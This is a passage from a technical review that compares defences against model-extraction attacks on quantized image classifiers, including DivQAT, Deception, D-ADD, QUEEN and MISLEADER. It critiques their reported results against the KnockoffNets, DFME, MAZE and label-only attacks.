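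Their own defence, also built into training, makes a network's outputs more alike for all images of the same class, so a student can learn less from them beyond the label. This doesn't necessarily make the network overconfident. They measured the entropy of the outputs, which is zero for complete certainty and rises as the probability spreads out, and found 0.102 for their network and 0.064 for a normally trained one, so the defended network was less certain on average. Measuring the entropy of a DivQAT network and its ordinary QAT counterpart would show whether DivQAT had raised or lowered confidence.

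Khaled and colleagues did not try any of these attacks on DivQAT. The losses are similar, so there is good reason to expect some of the attacks to work, but the high-temperature attack relies on information left in very small probabilities, and DivQAT may distribute its changes differently.

### What was new in DivQAT

Khaled and colleagues claim that DivQAT is the first method to change the quantization process so that training includes a defence against extraction. They also claim, more broadly, that existing defences do not alter the training algorithm and are "still added as an afterthought".

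The broad claim is wrong. Nasty Teacher did this four years earlier with nearly the same loss, and Ye and colleagues treat training-based defences as a separate category that includes a 2022 refinement of Nasty Teacher. Even Adaptive Misinformation, which Khaled and colleagues discuss, trains the victim to be less confident about unfamiliar images. Khaled and colleagues don't cite Nasty Teacher, perhaps because it comes from the distillation literature. But in their Nasty Teacher paper, Ma and colleagues describe the same threat of an outsider cloning a network from its inputs and outputs.

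The narrow claim still holds after this comparison because Ma and colleagues did not quantize their networks, though some other, earlier defence for quantized networks could exist. The combination is sensible because an owner who uses QAT already has a trained original for the quantized network to diverge from and already plans a second round of training, so the defence adds little extra work. Khaled and colleagues also tested it on 8-bit networks against attackers who lacked the victim's data. They did not test whether adding Nasty Teacher's temperature to the loss would protect a quantized network with less damage to its accuracy.

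## How the defences perform on quantized networks

Khaled and colleagues compared DivQAT with the two formulas, Reverse Sigmoid and Deception, on quantized ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, German traffic signs and house numbers. They applied the formulas to networks trained with ordinary QAT. They ran the KnockoffNets, DFME and MAZE attacks on every defended network and on three undefended versions of each classifier: the full-precision original, a PTQ version and a QAT version. For each defence, they chose a setting within the L1 limit of 0.6, measured against the ordinary QAT network.

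That limit restricts DivQAT more than the formulas. Two training runs rarely end with the same weights, so a DivQAT network would use up some of the 0.6 limit even with α at zero, while a formula with no noise uses none. But the tests put no limit on the victim's error, which DivQAT can raise considerably and the formulas hardly change.

### Copying an undefended quantized network

Rounding changes a network's outputs slightly, so quantization could interfere with copying even without a defence. The table gives the errors, in per cent, of the undefended victims and of the models stolen from them.

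| Data set | Network | Victim | KnockoffNets copy | DFME copy | MAZE copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Full precision | 16.37 | 20.56 | 42.82 | 67.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | PTQ | 16.69 | 21.17 | 43.18 | 74.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | QAT | 15.52 | 20.40 | 48.74 | 82.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | Full precision | 39.68 | 63.98 | 85.93 | 93.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | PTQ | 40.25 | 63.94 | 85.06 | 95.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | QAT | 36.33 | 58.52 | 86.02 | 97.84 |
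| Traffic signs | Full precision | 7.73 | 43.90 | 35.97 | 73.30 |
| Traffic signs | PTQ | 7.76 | 50.18 | 34.87 | 83.95 |
| Traffic signs | QAT | 7.23 | 50.18 | 34.87 | 83.95 |
| House numbers | Full precision | 5.82 | 9.22 | 6.89 | 7.18 |
| House numbers | PTQ | 5.87 | 9.22 | 6.48 | 49.90 |
| House numbers | QAT | 5.78 | 9.22 | 6.64 | 6.56 |

Quantization gave little protection against KnockoffNets. The copies of the three CIFAR-10 networks differ in accuracy by less than one point. On CIFAR-100, the extra training in QAT raised the victim's accuracy by 3.4 points and the copy's by 5.5. Only the traffic-sign classifier became harder to copy, by 6.3 points.

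The traffic-sign figures are suspect, however. The PTQ and QAT victims have different errors, yet the results of all three attacks on them are identical to two decimal places. The test set has about 12,000 images, so 0.01 percentage points is about one image. One row probably repeats the other's results by mistake. All three house-number copies are also listed at 9.22%, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the same figure appears for a fourth network, quantized for mobile processors.

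MAZE's results on house numbers differ sharply between networks, most likely because the attack is unstable. PTQ raised the victim's error by only 0.05 points, but the copy's error rose from 7.18% to 49.90%. Against the QAT network, the copy's error was 6.56%. Khaled and colleagues give one figure per test and report no repeated runs, so the size of the chance variation is unknown. Preliminary experiments with DFME by Truong and colleagues suggested that the copy's accuracy could depend heavily on the attacker's training settings.

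*Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) also found that quantization by itself did little to prevent copying. Its label-only attack used 50,000 of the victim's own training images to copy 8-bit and full-precision versions of two small classifiers from a standard benchmark for tiny devices. One classifier sorts CIFAR-10 images and the other detects whether a person is in the picture (Visual Wake Words). The table shows the percentage of inputs on which each copy gave the same answer as its victim.

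| Victim | Copy's architecture | 8-bit victim | Full-precision victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV1 | 83.8 | 83.4 |
| Person detection | ResNet-50 | 79.4 | 81.4 |
| Person detection | MobileNetV1 | 82.1 | 80.8 |

The differences are in both directions and never exceed two points. Huckelberry and colleagues attribute the similarity to the attack's use of labels, which quantization preserves. Slightly altered images designed using a copy cut the 8-bit CIFAR-10 victim's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%.

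Quantization also does little against membership inference, an attack that tests whether an example was in the training data. *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports little change at 4 to 8 bits in most settings.

One might expect DFME and MAZE to struggle more with 8-bit victims because they estimate slopes by nudging images very slightly. In Kariyappa and colleagues' settings for MAZE, a nudge has a total length of 0.001, spread over the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image. Each number changes by about 0.000014 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. A victim that rounds its input to 256 levels has a step size of 0.0078, over 500 times larger, so after rounding, a nudge would change only about six of the 3,072 numbers.

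A different attack, which also estimates slopes by nudging pixels but aims to make the victim misclassify images, provides some evidence for this effect. In earlier results quoted by Huckelberry and colleagues, it cut a full-precision CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 63.6 points but had no effect on the 8-bit version. The extraction results are less clear. DFME's copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier was 5.9 points worse when the victim was quantized with QAT but only 0.4 points worse with PTQ, although both methods round to 8 bits.

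### Error gaps under KnockoffNets

KnockoffNets is the most useful attack for comparing the defences because it made the best copies of both CIFAR victims, with far fewer queries than the data-free attacks. The table lists the error gaps in percentage points.

| Data set | QAT, undefended | Reverse Sigmoid | Deception | DivQAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20.40 − 15.52 = 4.88 | 21.77 − 15.52 = 6.25 | 24.21 − 15.55 = 8.66 | 23.52 − 20.03 = 3.49 |
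| CIFAR-100 | 58.52 − 36.33 = 22.19 | 57.76 − 36.33 = 21.43 | 65.28 − 36.35 = 28.93 | 65.29 − 42.38 = 22.91 |
| Traffic signs | 50.18 − 7.23 = 42.95 | 46.31 − 7.23 = 39.08 | 51.71 − 7.23 = 44.48 | 52.03 − 6.88 = 45.15 |
| House numbers | 9.22 − 5.78 = 3.44 | 9.52 − 5.78 = 3.74 | 18.43 − 5.78 = 12.65 | 20.97 − 9.28 = 11.69 |

Deception leaves a wider gap between the copy's error and the victim's than DivQAT does on every data set except traffic signs, where DivQAT's gap is 0.7 points wider. On CIFAR-10, DivQAT's gap is narrower than the undefended network's, because the defence added 3.1 points to the copy's error and 4.5 to the victim's. Deception raised the copy's error by more and added almost nothing to the victim's. On CIFAR-100, the copies were equally inaccurate under both defences, but the DivQAT victim misclassified 6 more images in every 100 than the Deception victim.

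DivQAT looks better if the owner cares only about how bad the copy is. By that measure it beats Deception on three of the four data sets, though by just 0.01 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 on traffic signs. On house numbers it leads by 2.5 points, but the victim loses 3.5 points.

DivQAT makes the victim less accurate than ordinary QAT does on three of the four data sets. It raises the error by 4.51 points on CIFAR-10, 6.05 on CIFAR-100 and 3.50 on house numbers, and lowers it by 0.35 on traffic signs. On house numbers the error goes from 5.78% to 9.28%, about 60% more mistakes. Khaled and colleagues describe DivQAT's accuracy as comparable to QAT's, with a loss of at most 3.66%, but they measure that loss against the full-precision original, which was less accurate than the QAT model on all four data sets.

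The same choice of baseline makes DivQAT's protection look weaker on CIFAR-100. Khaled and colleagues report that DivQAT raises the error of the KnockoffNets copy by 1.30 points, but the increase is 6.77 points when compared with a copy of the QAT network.

Reverse Sigmoid gave almost no protection in these tests. In 7 of the 12 combinations of data set and attack, the stolen copy was more accurate with Reverse Sigmoid than with no defence. On traffic signs, the KnockoffNets copy's error fell by 3.9 points. Reverse Sigmoid makes confident answers softer, and softer probabilities can be easier to learn from, so some of these improvements may be real, but they may also be due to chance. If chance can shift the error of a traffic-sign copy by almost 4 points, the increases of 1.5 points under Deception and 1.9 under DivQAT on that data set are very weak evidence that those defences work.

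Khaled and colleagues also tested both defences on PTQ and QAT networks in 2023, and Deception matched or beat Reverse Sigmoid in most cases. At an L1 distance of 0.5 on PTQ networks, they report that Deception increased the stolen model's error "to between 5% and 20%". They presumably mean "by", since the copy of their undefended full-precision CIFAR-100 network already had an error of 57%. In the later tests, which used QAT victims and a looser limit of 0.6, Deception added between 1.5 and 9.2 points to the error.

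Khaled and colleagues also repeated the KnockoffNets attack with four architectures for the copy. DivQAT raised the copy's error and its disagreement with the victim in most cases. MobileNetV2, a lightweight network, often made the worst copy, which they take as proof that DivQAT makes learning harder for weaker attackers. But a small network may well make a worse copy of an undefended victim too, so testing this claim requires comparing how much DivQAT raises each architecture's error.

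### DivQAT against data-free attacks

DivQAT's best results are against the two data-free attacks, DFME and MAZE. It was the only defence that raised the stolen model's error above the undefended QAT result in all 12 tests. Deception did so in nine, and the other three were all MAZE tests. The table gives the stolen model's error under both attacks, in per cent.

| Data set | Attack | QAT, undefended | Reverse Sigmoid | Deception | DivQAT |
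|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DFME | 48.74 | 46.80 | 67.98 | 69.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | MAZE | 82.97 | 77.61 | 72.00 | 90.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | DFME | 86.02 | 86.88 | 87.03 | 95.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | MAZE | 97.84 | 94.72 | 95.87 | 98.20 |
| Traffic signs | DFME | 34.87 | 36.52 | 44.58 | 64.76 |
| Traffic signs | MAZE | 83.95 | 78.80 | 82.02 | 93.25 |
| House numbers | DFME | 6.64 | 5.93 | 13.50 | 84.06 |
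| House numbers | MAZE | 6.56 | 32.45 | 18.04 | 92.24 |

Several of these attacks had already failed without any defence. Random guessing on CIFAR-100 has an error of 99%, so DivQAT could hardly worsen a MAZE copy whose error was already 97.84%. The house-number results are much more informative. Both data-free attacks copied the undefended QAT network almost perfectly, but under DivQAT neither did much better than random guessing. The victim's own error rose by only 3.5 points, too little to explain the 77-point rise in the DFME copy's error.

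The traffic-sign results under DFME are also hard to explain by a less accurate victim. The DivQAT victim was slightly more accurate than the QAT one, yet the copy's error rose from 34.87% to 64.76%. Even if the undefended figure belongs to the PTQ network, the rise is almost the same when measured from the full-precision network's 35.97%.

Khaled and colleagues suggest that the altered probabilities degrade the images the attacker's generator makes. Overconfidence could have the same effect. If a network assigns a probability close to 1 to every answer it gives, a small change to the image hardly changes its output, so the attacker's estimate of the gradient is close to zero and the generator can't learn which images to make. If overconfidence explains the strong results against DFME and MAZE, those results would come with misleading confidence scores for customers.

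An attacker whose data-free attack fails can switch to KnockoffNets, so the owner's protection depends on the best copy any of the attacks can produce. For the two CIFAR victims, KnockoffNets always produces the best copy, so the gaps given earlier don't change. For the other two victims, the table gives the lowest error among the three attacks, with the resulting gap in brackets.

| Data set | QAT, undefended | Reverse Sigmoid | Deception | DivQAT |
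|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 34.87 (27.6) | 36.52 (29.3) | 44.58 (37.4) | 52.03 (45.2) |
| House numbers | 6.56 (0.8) | 5.93 (0.2) | 13.50 (7.7) | 20.97 (11.7) |

When all three attacks are counted, DivQAT leads Deception by 7.8 points on traffic signs and 4.0 on house numbers, while Deception leads on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. DivQAT leads on the first two data sets because it blocks DFME, leaving KnockoffNets as the strongest attack, whereas DFME works better than KnockoffNets against Deception.

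This comparison assumes that the attacker can send 20 million queries. Huckelberry and colleagues timed queries on three small commercial boards and estimated that 50,000 CIFAR-10 queries would take half an hour on the fastest and 3.4 hours on the slowest. At those speeds, 20 million queries would take about eight days on the fastest board and eight weeks on the slowest. A patient attacker who owns the device could send that many, provided the device outputs probabilities. The attack by Huckelberry and colleagues assumed a device that revealed only the top class.

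The attacks in the DivQAT tests could also have been stronger. Kariyappa and colleagues attacked a full-precision traffic-sign classifier and got copies with an error of 11.7% using MAZE and 10.1% using KnockoffNets. In the DivQAT tests, the errors were 73.30% and 43.90%, even though KnockoffNets used CIFAR-10 images in both cases. The networks and training settings differed, but gaps this large suggest that a better-tuned attacker could copy the traffic-sign victims much more accurately than any attack in the DivQAT tests did.

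### Combining DivQAT with a formula

An owner can combine DivQAT with a formula, which then alters the output of the DivQAT network. Khaled and colleagues tested both combinations against KnockoffNets with the same L1 limit of 0.6. The table gives the error gaps, in percentage points.

| Data set | QAT + Reverse Sigmoid | DivQAT + Reverse Sigmoid | QAT + Deception | DivQAT + Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
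| CIFAR-10 | 6.3 | 7.9 | 8.7 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.4 | 24.6 | 28.9 | 32.6 |
| Traffic signs | 39.1 | 47.4 | 44.5 | 52.4 |
| House numbers | 3.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 15.0 |

DivQAT with Deception has the widest gap on all four data sets and is DivQAT's best result against KnockoffNets. Compared with Deception on an ordinary QAT network, it added between 2.1 and 7.7 points to the copy's error. The victim's error rose by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100, and fell slightly on the other two. Deception on an ordinary QAT network beats DivQAT with Reverse Sigmoid on every data set except traffic signs.

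The victim is surprisingly more accurate with DivQAT and Deception combined than with DivQAT alone. Its error falls from 20.03% to 16.24% on CIFAR-10, from 42.38% to 36.87% on CIFAR-100 and from 9.28% to 5.57% on house numbers. Deception can't have corrected so many answers, because its noise rarely changes the top class. Khaled and colleagues probably used networks trained with a smaller α for the combinations, which would also leave more of the L1 budget for the formula, but their tables don't give the values of α.

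Without results for those milder networks on their own, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from each defence. Such a network might even have a wider gap on CIFAR-10 than the one reported for DivQAT alone, because it would reduce the victim's accuracy less. The combinations were also tested only against KnockoffNets. If they do use a smaller α, they may have lost some of DivQAT's main strength, its resistance to DFME and MAZE.

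### Server and mobile versions

The DivQAT results so far all come from networks quantized for servers, although the method is meant for small devices. Khaled and colleagues also quantized networks for mobile processors and attacked them with KnockoffNets. The table compares the two versions, with errors in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

| Data set | Version | Victim, QAT | Victim, DivQAT | Copy, QAT | Copy, DivQAT | Gap, QAT | Gap, DivQAT |
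|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Server | 15.52 | 20.03 | 20.40 | 23.52 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mobile | 15.51 | 18.86 | 21.37 | 24.12 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Server | 36.33 | 42.38 | 58.52 | 65.29 | 22.2 | 22.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mobile | 36.37 | 37.60 | 58.97 | 61.88 | 22.6 | 24.3 |
| Traffic signs | Server | 7.23 | 6.88 | 50.18 | 52.03 | 43.0 | 45.2 |
| Traffic signs | Mobile | 7.28 | 6.62 | 51.65 | 53.55 | 44.4 | 46.9 |
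| House numbers | Server | 5.78 | 9.28 | 9.22 | 20.97 | 3.4 | 11.7 |
| House numbers | Mobile | 5.74 | 9.37 | 9.22 | 14.92 | 3.5 | 5.6 |

DivQAT lowered the copy's accuracy in every mobile test, by 1.9 to 5.7 points. On CIFAR-10 it again harmed the victim more than the copy. The trade-off on CIFAR-100 is better with the mobile version, because the victim loses 1.2 points instead of 6.0 and the gap between victim and copy is wider. On house numbers, the copy loses 5.7 points, about half the 11.8 it lost in the earlier tests, while the victim loses about as much as it did then.

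The ordinary QAT networks are almost equally accurate in the two versions, so the change of processor hardly affects accuracy without the defence. The DivQAT networks differ much more, perhaps because Khaled and colleagues chose a different α for each version or because training with the divergence term varies from run to run. They did not test Reverse Sigmoid, Deception or the data-free attacks on the mobile networks, so there is no direct comparison with Deception on the hardware that DivQAT is designed for.

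## Other defences scored on the same four points

The published table omits several defences against the same attacks. This section scores five of them, from 2024 to 2026, using definitions of "fast" and "low perturbation" inferred from the table's ticks for Adaptive Misinformation. That defence gets a tick for speed although it takes up to twice as long per query as an undefended network, so a defence counts as fast here if it takes less than twice as long. It also gets a tick for low perturbation, although its answers to flagged queries are entirely false. That tick makes sense only if the column describes the answers honest customers receive, so the scores here use the same reading.

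### D-ADD: judging an account by its recent queries

Adaptive Misinformation judges each image separately, so an honest customer's unusual picture looks like an attack. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, proposed D-ADD, which judges an account's recent queries together. The owner first runs the training images through the network and records their features, the values just before the last layer. For each class, the owner stores the mean of these features and their covariance, which describes how they vary together. The service also keeps the features of each account's latest queries, 64 of them in most of the tests. It sorts them by predicted class and measures how far each group lies from the training data:

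d = ‖μ − μ′‖² + tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training images in a class, and μ′ and Σ′ are those of the account's queries. With a single feature, d is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

Suppose the training cats have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. An account has sent 16 pictures. The network classified 12 of them as cats, and those 12 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The distance for cats is 4 + 1 = 5. If the other four pictures match the training dogs exactly, their distance is 0. Weighted by the number of pictures, the account's score is 12/16 × 5 + 4/16 × 0 = 3.75. If the score exceeds a threshold, the service returns a random answer.

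Mei and colleagues compared D-ADD with a plain confidence threshold on a CIFAR-10 classifier, setting both to accept 95% of honest queries. The threshold let through 34% of the attacker's CIFAR-100 images, while D-ADD, applied to eight queries at a time, let through none. When the honest queries came from a different dataset than the training images, the threshold let through 58% of the attacker's images and D-ADD, applied to 16 queries at a time, let through about 1%.

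With D-ADD, the accuracy of a KnockoffNets copy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.1% to 10.3%, about the level of random guessing, while the victim's accuracy stayed at 94.3%. Random answers also defeat an attacker who uses only labels. In a data-free attack of that kind, the copy's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 10.9%.

These results depend on honest customers' images generally resembling the training data more than the attacker's do. Mei and colleagues tested an attacker who had 5,000 genuine CIFAR-10 images and mixed them evenly among the other images. The copy reached 25.9%, far below the 70.8% that the attacker got by training only on answers to the genuine images.

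In a longer version, *D-ADD*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pulled each query's features towards the class means before measuring the distance. For CIFAR-100, this let them shorten the history from 256 queries to 32. They write that the victim model loses less than 0.1% accuracy, but their results show losses of 0.28 points on handwritten digits and 0.37 on CIFAR-100.

D-ADD needs no second network and no retraining, but the evidence for its tick on speed is weaker. Mei and colleagues report a delay of under 5 milliseconds per query and call it negligible, which is true for queries sent over the internet. However, they used a server with a powerful graphics card and don't give the time without the defence. In the 2023 tests by Khaled and colleagues, an undefended CIFAR-10 prediction took 0.10 milliseconds.

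Memory would be a problem on a small device. Mei and colleagues count the 64 kilobytes needed to store 64 past queries with 256 features each, but not the class statistics. A 256 × 256 covariance matrix takes about 260 kilobytes at 32 bits, so ten classes need 2.6 megabytes, more than many 8-bit networks occupy. Storing only the variance of each feature would take one kilobyte per class, but might weaken the detector.

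A device also has no accounts. Huckelberry and colleagues attacked their boards with a microcontroller that imitated the camera and fed in images. The device could keep one history for all its queries, but D-ADD fills a new history with training examples so that new customers get true answers. An attacker could keep getting true answers by restarting the device every few queries, unless the history survives a restart. Mei and colleagues did not test D-ADD on quantized networks.

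### QUEEN: limiting how much of each class a user can cover

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *QUEEN* that typical images of a class are better training data for a copy than unusual ones, so their defence limits how many true answers a user can get about typical images. A small extra network reduces the victim's features to two coordinates, so each image becomes a point on a plane and each class a cluster. The sensitive region is a circle around the cluster's centre, and its radius is the average distance of the training images from that centre.

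Each new query inside the circle covers a small disc, which is larger near the centre. QUEEN adds up the disc areas for each class and starts to give false answers once they cover a set share of the circle, 20% in the main tests. If the circle's radius is 20 times the basic radius of a disc, a query at the centre covers about 0.2% of the circle and one at the edge about 0.06%. A user would then reach the limit after roughly 100 to 320 distinct queries in that class.

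QUEEN designs its false answers to reverse the copy's learning. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the copy's logits is a − y, where a is the copy's probabilities and y is the victim's. To reverse it, the defender needs an answer ỹ for which a − ỹ = −(a − y), so ỹ = 2a − y. Because the defender can't see a, it estimates a by averaging the outputs of several surrogates. If the victim's answer for the cat photograph is (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and the surrogates' average is (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), QUEEN returns (0.10, 0.52, 0.38). This changes the top class to "dog", and the L1 distance from the victim's answer is 1.60. When the formula gives negative numbers, QUEEN uses the valid answer closest to it in direction.

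For images outside the sensitive region, QUEEN alters answers from the first query. It shifts the image's features towards the most distant class and stops just before the top class changes. Honest customers also get these altered answers, probably often, because the region's boundary is set at the average distance, which leaves many ordinary images outside.

Chen and colleagues used KnockoffNets with 50,000 queries to attack networks defended by QUEEN. On CIFAR-10, the defence cut the accuracy of a copy trained directly on the victim's answers from 87.4% to 10.0%. But a copy trained only on the labels still reached 81.2%, and an attack that estimates the original probabilities from the altered ones reached 84.2%. The victim's own accuracy fell from 92.7% to 90.0%. Against the best attack, the gap between the copy's error and the victim's therefore grew only from 5.3 points to 5.8. QUEEN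 did much better on a dataset of 200 bird species, where the accuracy of the best copy fell from 80.8% to 70.2% and the victim's fell by 1.7 points.

QUEEN gets a cross on all four points. It is too slow to earn a tick for inference cost. A thousand CIFAR-10 queries took 4.28 seconds with QUEEN, compared with 1.28 without a defence, 2.37 with Adaptive Misinformation and 30.76 with MAD. QUEEN also needs auxiliary models, somewhat reduces accuracy for honest customers, and leaves the victim model's training unchanged.

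Even so, QUEEN might suit a small device better than MAD. It worked almost as well with one surrogate as with ten, limiting one type of copy to 52.1% accuracy with one and 50.2% with ten. QUEEN needs only the surrogate's predictions, not its gradients, so the surrogate could also run at 8 bits. The history stores only two coordinates per recorded query. However, 8-bit rounding could erase the small feature shifts, so the last layers might need higher precision. Chen and colleagues did not test QUEEN at 8 bits.

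### MISLEADER: training against a simulated thief

The defence in *MISLEADER* makes no attempt to identify attackers. The owner trains a replacement for the victim while a simulated attacker tries to copy it. To imitate the attacker's queries, the owner crops, distorts and recolours the training images. A practice copy learns from the replacement's answers to these images. The owner then adjusts the replacement to lower

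loss = disagreement with the victim and the true labels − λ × KL divergence between the practice copy and the replacement

The first term uses clean images and the second uses the altered ones. MISLEADER trains the two networks alternately. Unlike DivQAT, which pushes the network away from a fixed original, it pushes the network away from a copy that keeps learning to match it.

The owner repeats this with three architectures (ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-121), deploys all three models and averages their probabilities. The table gives the stolen models' accuracy (in per cent) when the original victim was a ResNet-34.

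| Attack | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, MISLEADER | CIFAR-100, undefended | CIFAR-100, MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | 87.4 | 40.7 | 58.7 | 15.3 |
| Data-free, labels only | 84.7 | 71.0 | 72.6 | 55.8 |
| KnockoffNets | 85.4 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 28.8 |

The service defended by MISLEADER was slightly more accurate than the original victim, with 95.5% instead of 94.9% on CIFAR-10 and 78.2% instead of 76.7% on CIFAR-100. MISLEADER lowered the accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 copy by 16 points without reducing the service's own accuracy, a much better tradeoff than QUEEN's on the same data set.

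The paper doesn't show how much of this comes from the simulated attacker, because it has no ordinary ensemble for comparison. Averaging three different networks often improves accuracy, and it may make copying harder by itself. The main aim was to stop assuming that an attacker's queries are unfamiliar, but the experiments do little to test the defence against attackers who have the same kind of data as the victim. The data-free attacks generate their images, and the KnockoffNets queries were only similar to the training data.

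The paper gives no figures for time or memory. The standard versions of the three networks have about 23 million weights in total, and ResNet-34 has about 22 million, so the ensemble takes up little more memory than the network it replaced. An owner whose victim model is already small would have more trouble fitting three networks in its place. Each member would also need PTQ or QAT, and rounding might undo part of what it learned from the simulated attack. The experiments include no quantized networks.

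### Defences from 2026

*ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) adapts Savani and colleagues' antidistillation sampling to image classifiers. Like the original method, it uses two slightly shifted surrogates to give each class a value. In ADS-C, this value is higher for classes that would mislead a copy more. ADS-C adds the values to the victim's log-probabilities, but limits their strength for each image so that the top class never changes.

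Suppose the values for the cat photograph are −1 for cat, 1 for dog and 3 for truck. "Truck" would overtake "cat" at a strength of ln(0.90/0.02) / 4 = 0.95, so ADS-C has to stay just below that. At this limit, the answer is about (0.39, 0.23, 0.38). The label is still right, but the L1 distance is 1.0 and the confidence score is useless.

The defence reduced the accuracy of copies by 29.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.4 on CIFAR-100, and the victim lost none. However, copies trained on the labels alone were 29.7 and 17.1 points more accurate than these copies, so an attacker who ignores the probabilities loses at most about 0.3 points of accuracy.

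On CIFAR-10, the victim had 56 layers and the surrogate 20, so two passes through the surrogate add roughly 70% to the computation. Memory would be the bigger obstacle on a device, because the shifted surrogates can't be rounded to 8 bits. Two such surrogates take about 2.2 megabytes at 32 bits, while the victim takes 0.85 megabytes at 8 bits.

*Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to the logits returned to accounts that a separate detector has flagged. The owner chooses how far accuracy should fall, and Caliber calculates the noise from the typical gap between the network's top two logits. It needs no second network and no retraining. The tests include three language models quantized to 4 bits, whose accuracy came within 3.4% of each target. These results show that an owner can control the loss of accuracy on a quantized network, but they don't measure how well an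 attacker could copy one.

A device has no accounts to flag, so it would have to add this noise for every user. If the noise is drawn anew for each query, the device's owner could also send the same image 16 times and average the answers, which cuts the variance of the noise to a sixteenth. Wang and colleagues suggest deriving the noise from the image, so that repeated queries return the same answer.

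Other work from 2026 on small devices addresses different ways of stealing a network. *MirageNet* (2026) uses secure hardware to protect the stored weights, so a thief has to query the network instead. *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) removes timing differences that could reveal how a network works. TraintoDefend trains networks to resist exact recovery of their weights, but *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) reports an attack that defeats it. *How Vulnerable Are Edge LLMs?* (2026) reports that quantization is no defence against copying by query. The main evidence on defended 8-bit networks is still the tests that Khaled and colleagues ran on Reverse Sigmoid, Deception and DivQAT.

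### Which combinations exist

| Defence | Fast inference | No auxiliary model | Low perturbation | Integrated in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-ADD | ✓ (claimed) | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| QUEEN | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| MISLEADER | not measured | ✗ | ✓ (accuracy only) | ✓ |
| ADS-C | ✓ (estimated) | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Caliber | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |

Caliber gets a cross for perturbation because it lowers accuracy on purpose and relies on another system to spare honest customers. It has the same marks as Reverse Sigmoid, and D-ADD has the same marks as Deception. QUEEN, ADS-C and MISLEADER (whatever its speed) have combinations of marks that do not appear in the published table. The eleven defences cover 8 of the 16 possible combinations.

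Four of the empty combinations have slow inference but no auxiliary model. They are probably empty because slow inference usually comes from running a second network, although D-ADD could fall into one of them on a chip that handles large matrices slowly. Three more are for defences that are built into training and distort the outputs heavily.

DivQAT is the only one of the eleven defences with four ticks. Nasty Teacher is also built into training, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists MeCo, AAUG and Beowulf as other defences of this kind. An owner with room for only one network could deploy a single member of the MISLEADER ensemble. In the MISLEADER experiments on single members, which were run at full precision, the attacker did best with a copy that had the same architecture as the member.

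## Attackers the experiments leave out

Every attacker in the DivQAT tests trains on the returned probabilities as they are and reaches the network only through an API. Real attackers can also use only the labels, estimate the original probabilities from the altered ones, or open the device and read the network from its memory.

### Training on labels alone

A defence that never changes the top class can't make the copy worse than one trained only on the victim's labels, however much noise it adds. Lee and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 whether an attacker who knew about Reverse Sigmoid could do better than by using labels alone. The table shows how often each copy gave the same top class as the victim.

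| Attack | Agreement, per cent |
|---|---|
| No defence, full probabilities | 82 |
| Train on the altered probabilities | 40 |
| Build the same formula into the copy | 10 |
| Minimise squared error instead of cross-entropy | 18 |
| Train a small network to undo the noise | 22 |
| Use labels only | 78 |

The three attacks designed to work around the noise did worse than an attack that ignored the defence. A copy trained only on the model's output labels came within four points of the result obtained without the defence.

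The label-only attack needs about four times as many queries, but the 14,400 extra queries are a weak deterrent to copying a network whose training data took years to label. They would cost between $14 and $144 at the 2018 prices that Lee and colleagues quote, $1 to $10 per thousand. On a device there is no fee, and the extra queries would take between nine minutes and an hour at the speeds Huckelberry and colleagues measured.

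An attacker who sees only labels needs more images, which can be harder to get than more queries. On handwritten digits, a copy trained on 300 images with probabilities reached 97% agreement with the original, while a copy trained on labels alone needed 19,200 images to reach 96%. An attacker with a few hundred medical scans may have no way to collect thousands more, so a defence that makes the probabilities useless could protect a medical classifier well.

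Mazeika and colleagues also tested GRAD² against label-only copying on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In most settings, the label-only copies had higher error than those trained on GRAD²'s altered probabilities, which they present as evidence that the defence is robust. But the label-only copies did comparatively better when the defence perturbed more strongly. An attacker can train both kinds of copy on the same recorded answers and keep the better one, so stronger perturbation protects the model less than the main GRAD² results suggest.

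Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, measured how much returning only labels protects a model. They attacked four classifiers with KnockoffNets and several training strategies. The best copies made from labels were less accurate than the best copies made from full probabilities by 18.0 points on birds, 7.2 on 256 kinds of everyday object, 4.8 on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on CIFAR-10. No defence that preserves the top class could have done better than returning only labels against these attackers, so such a defence has almost nothing to gain on CIFAR-10.

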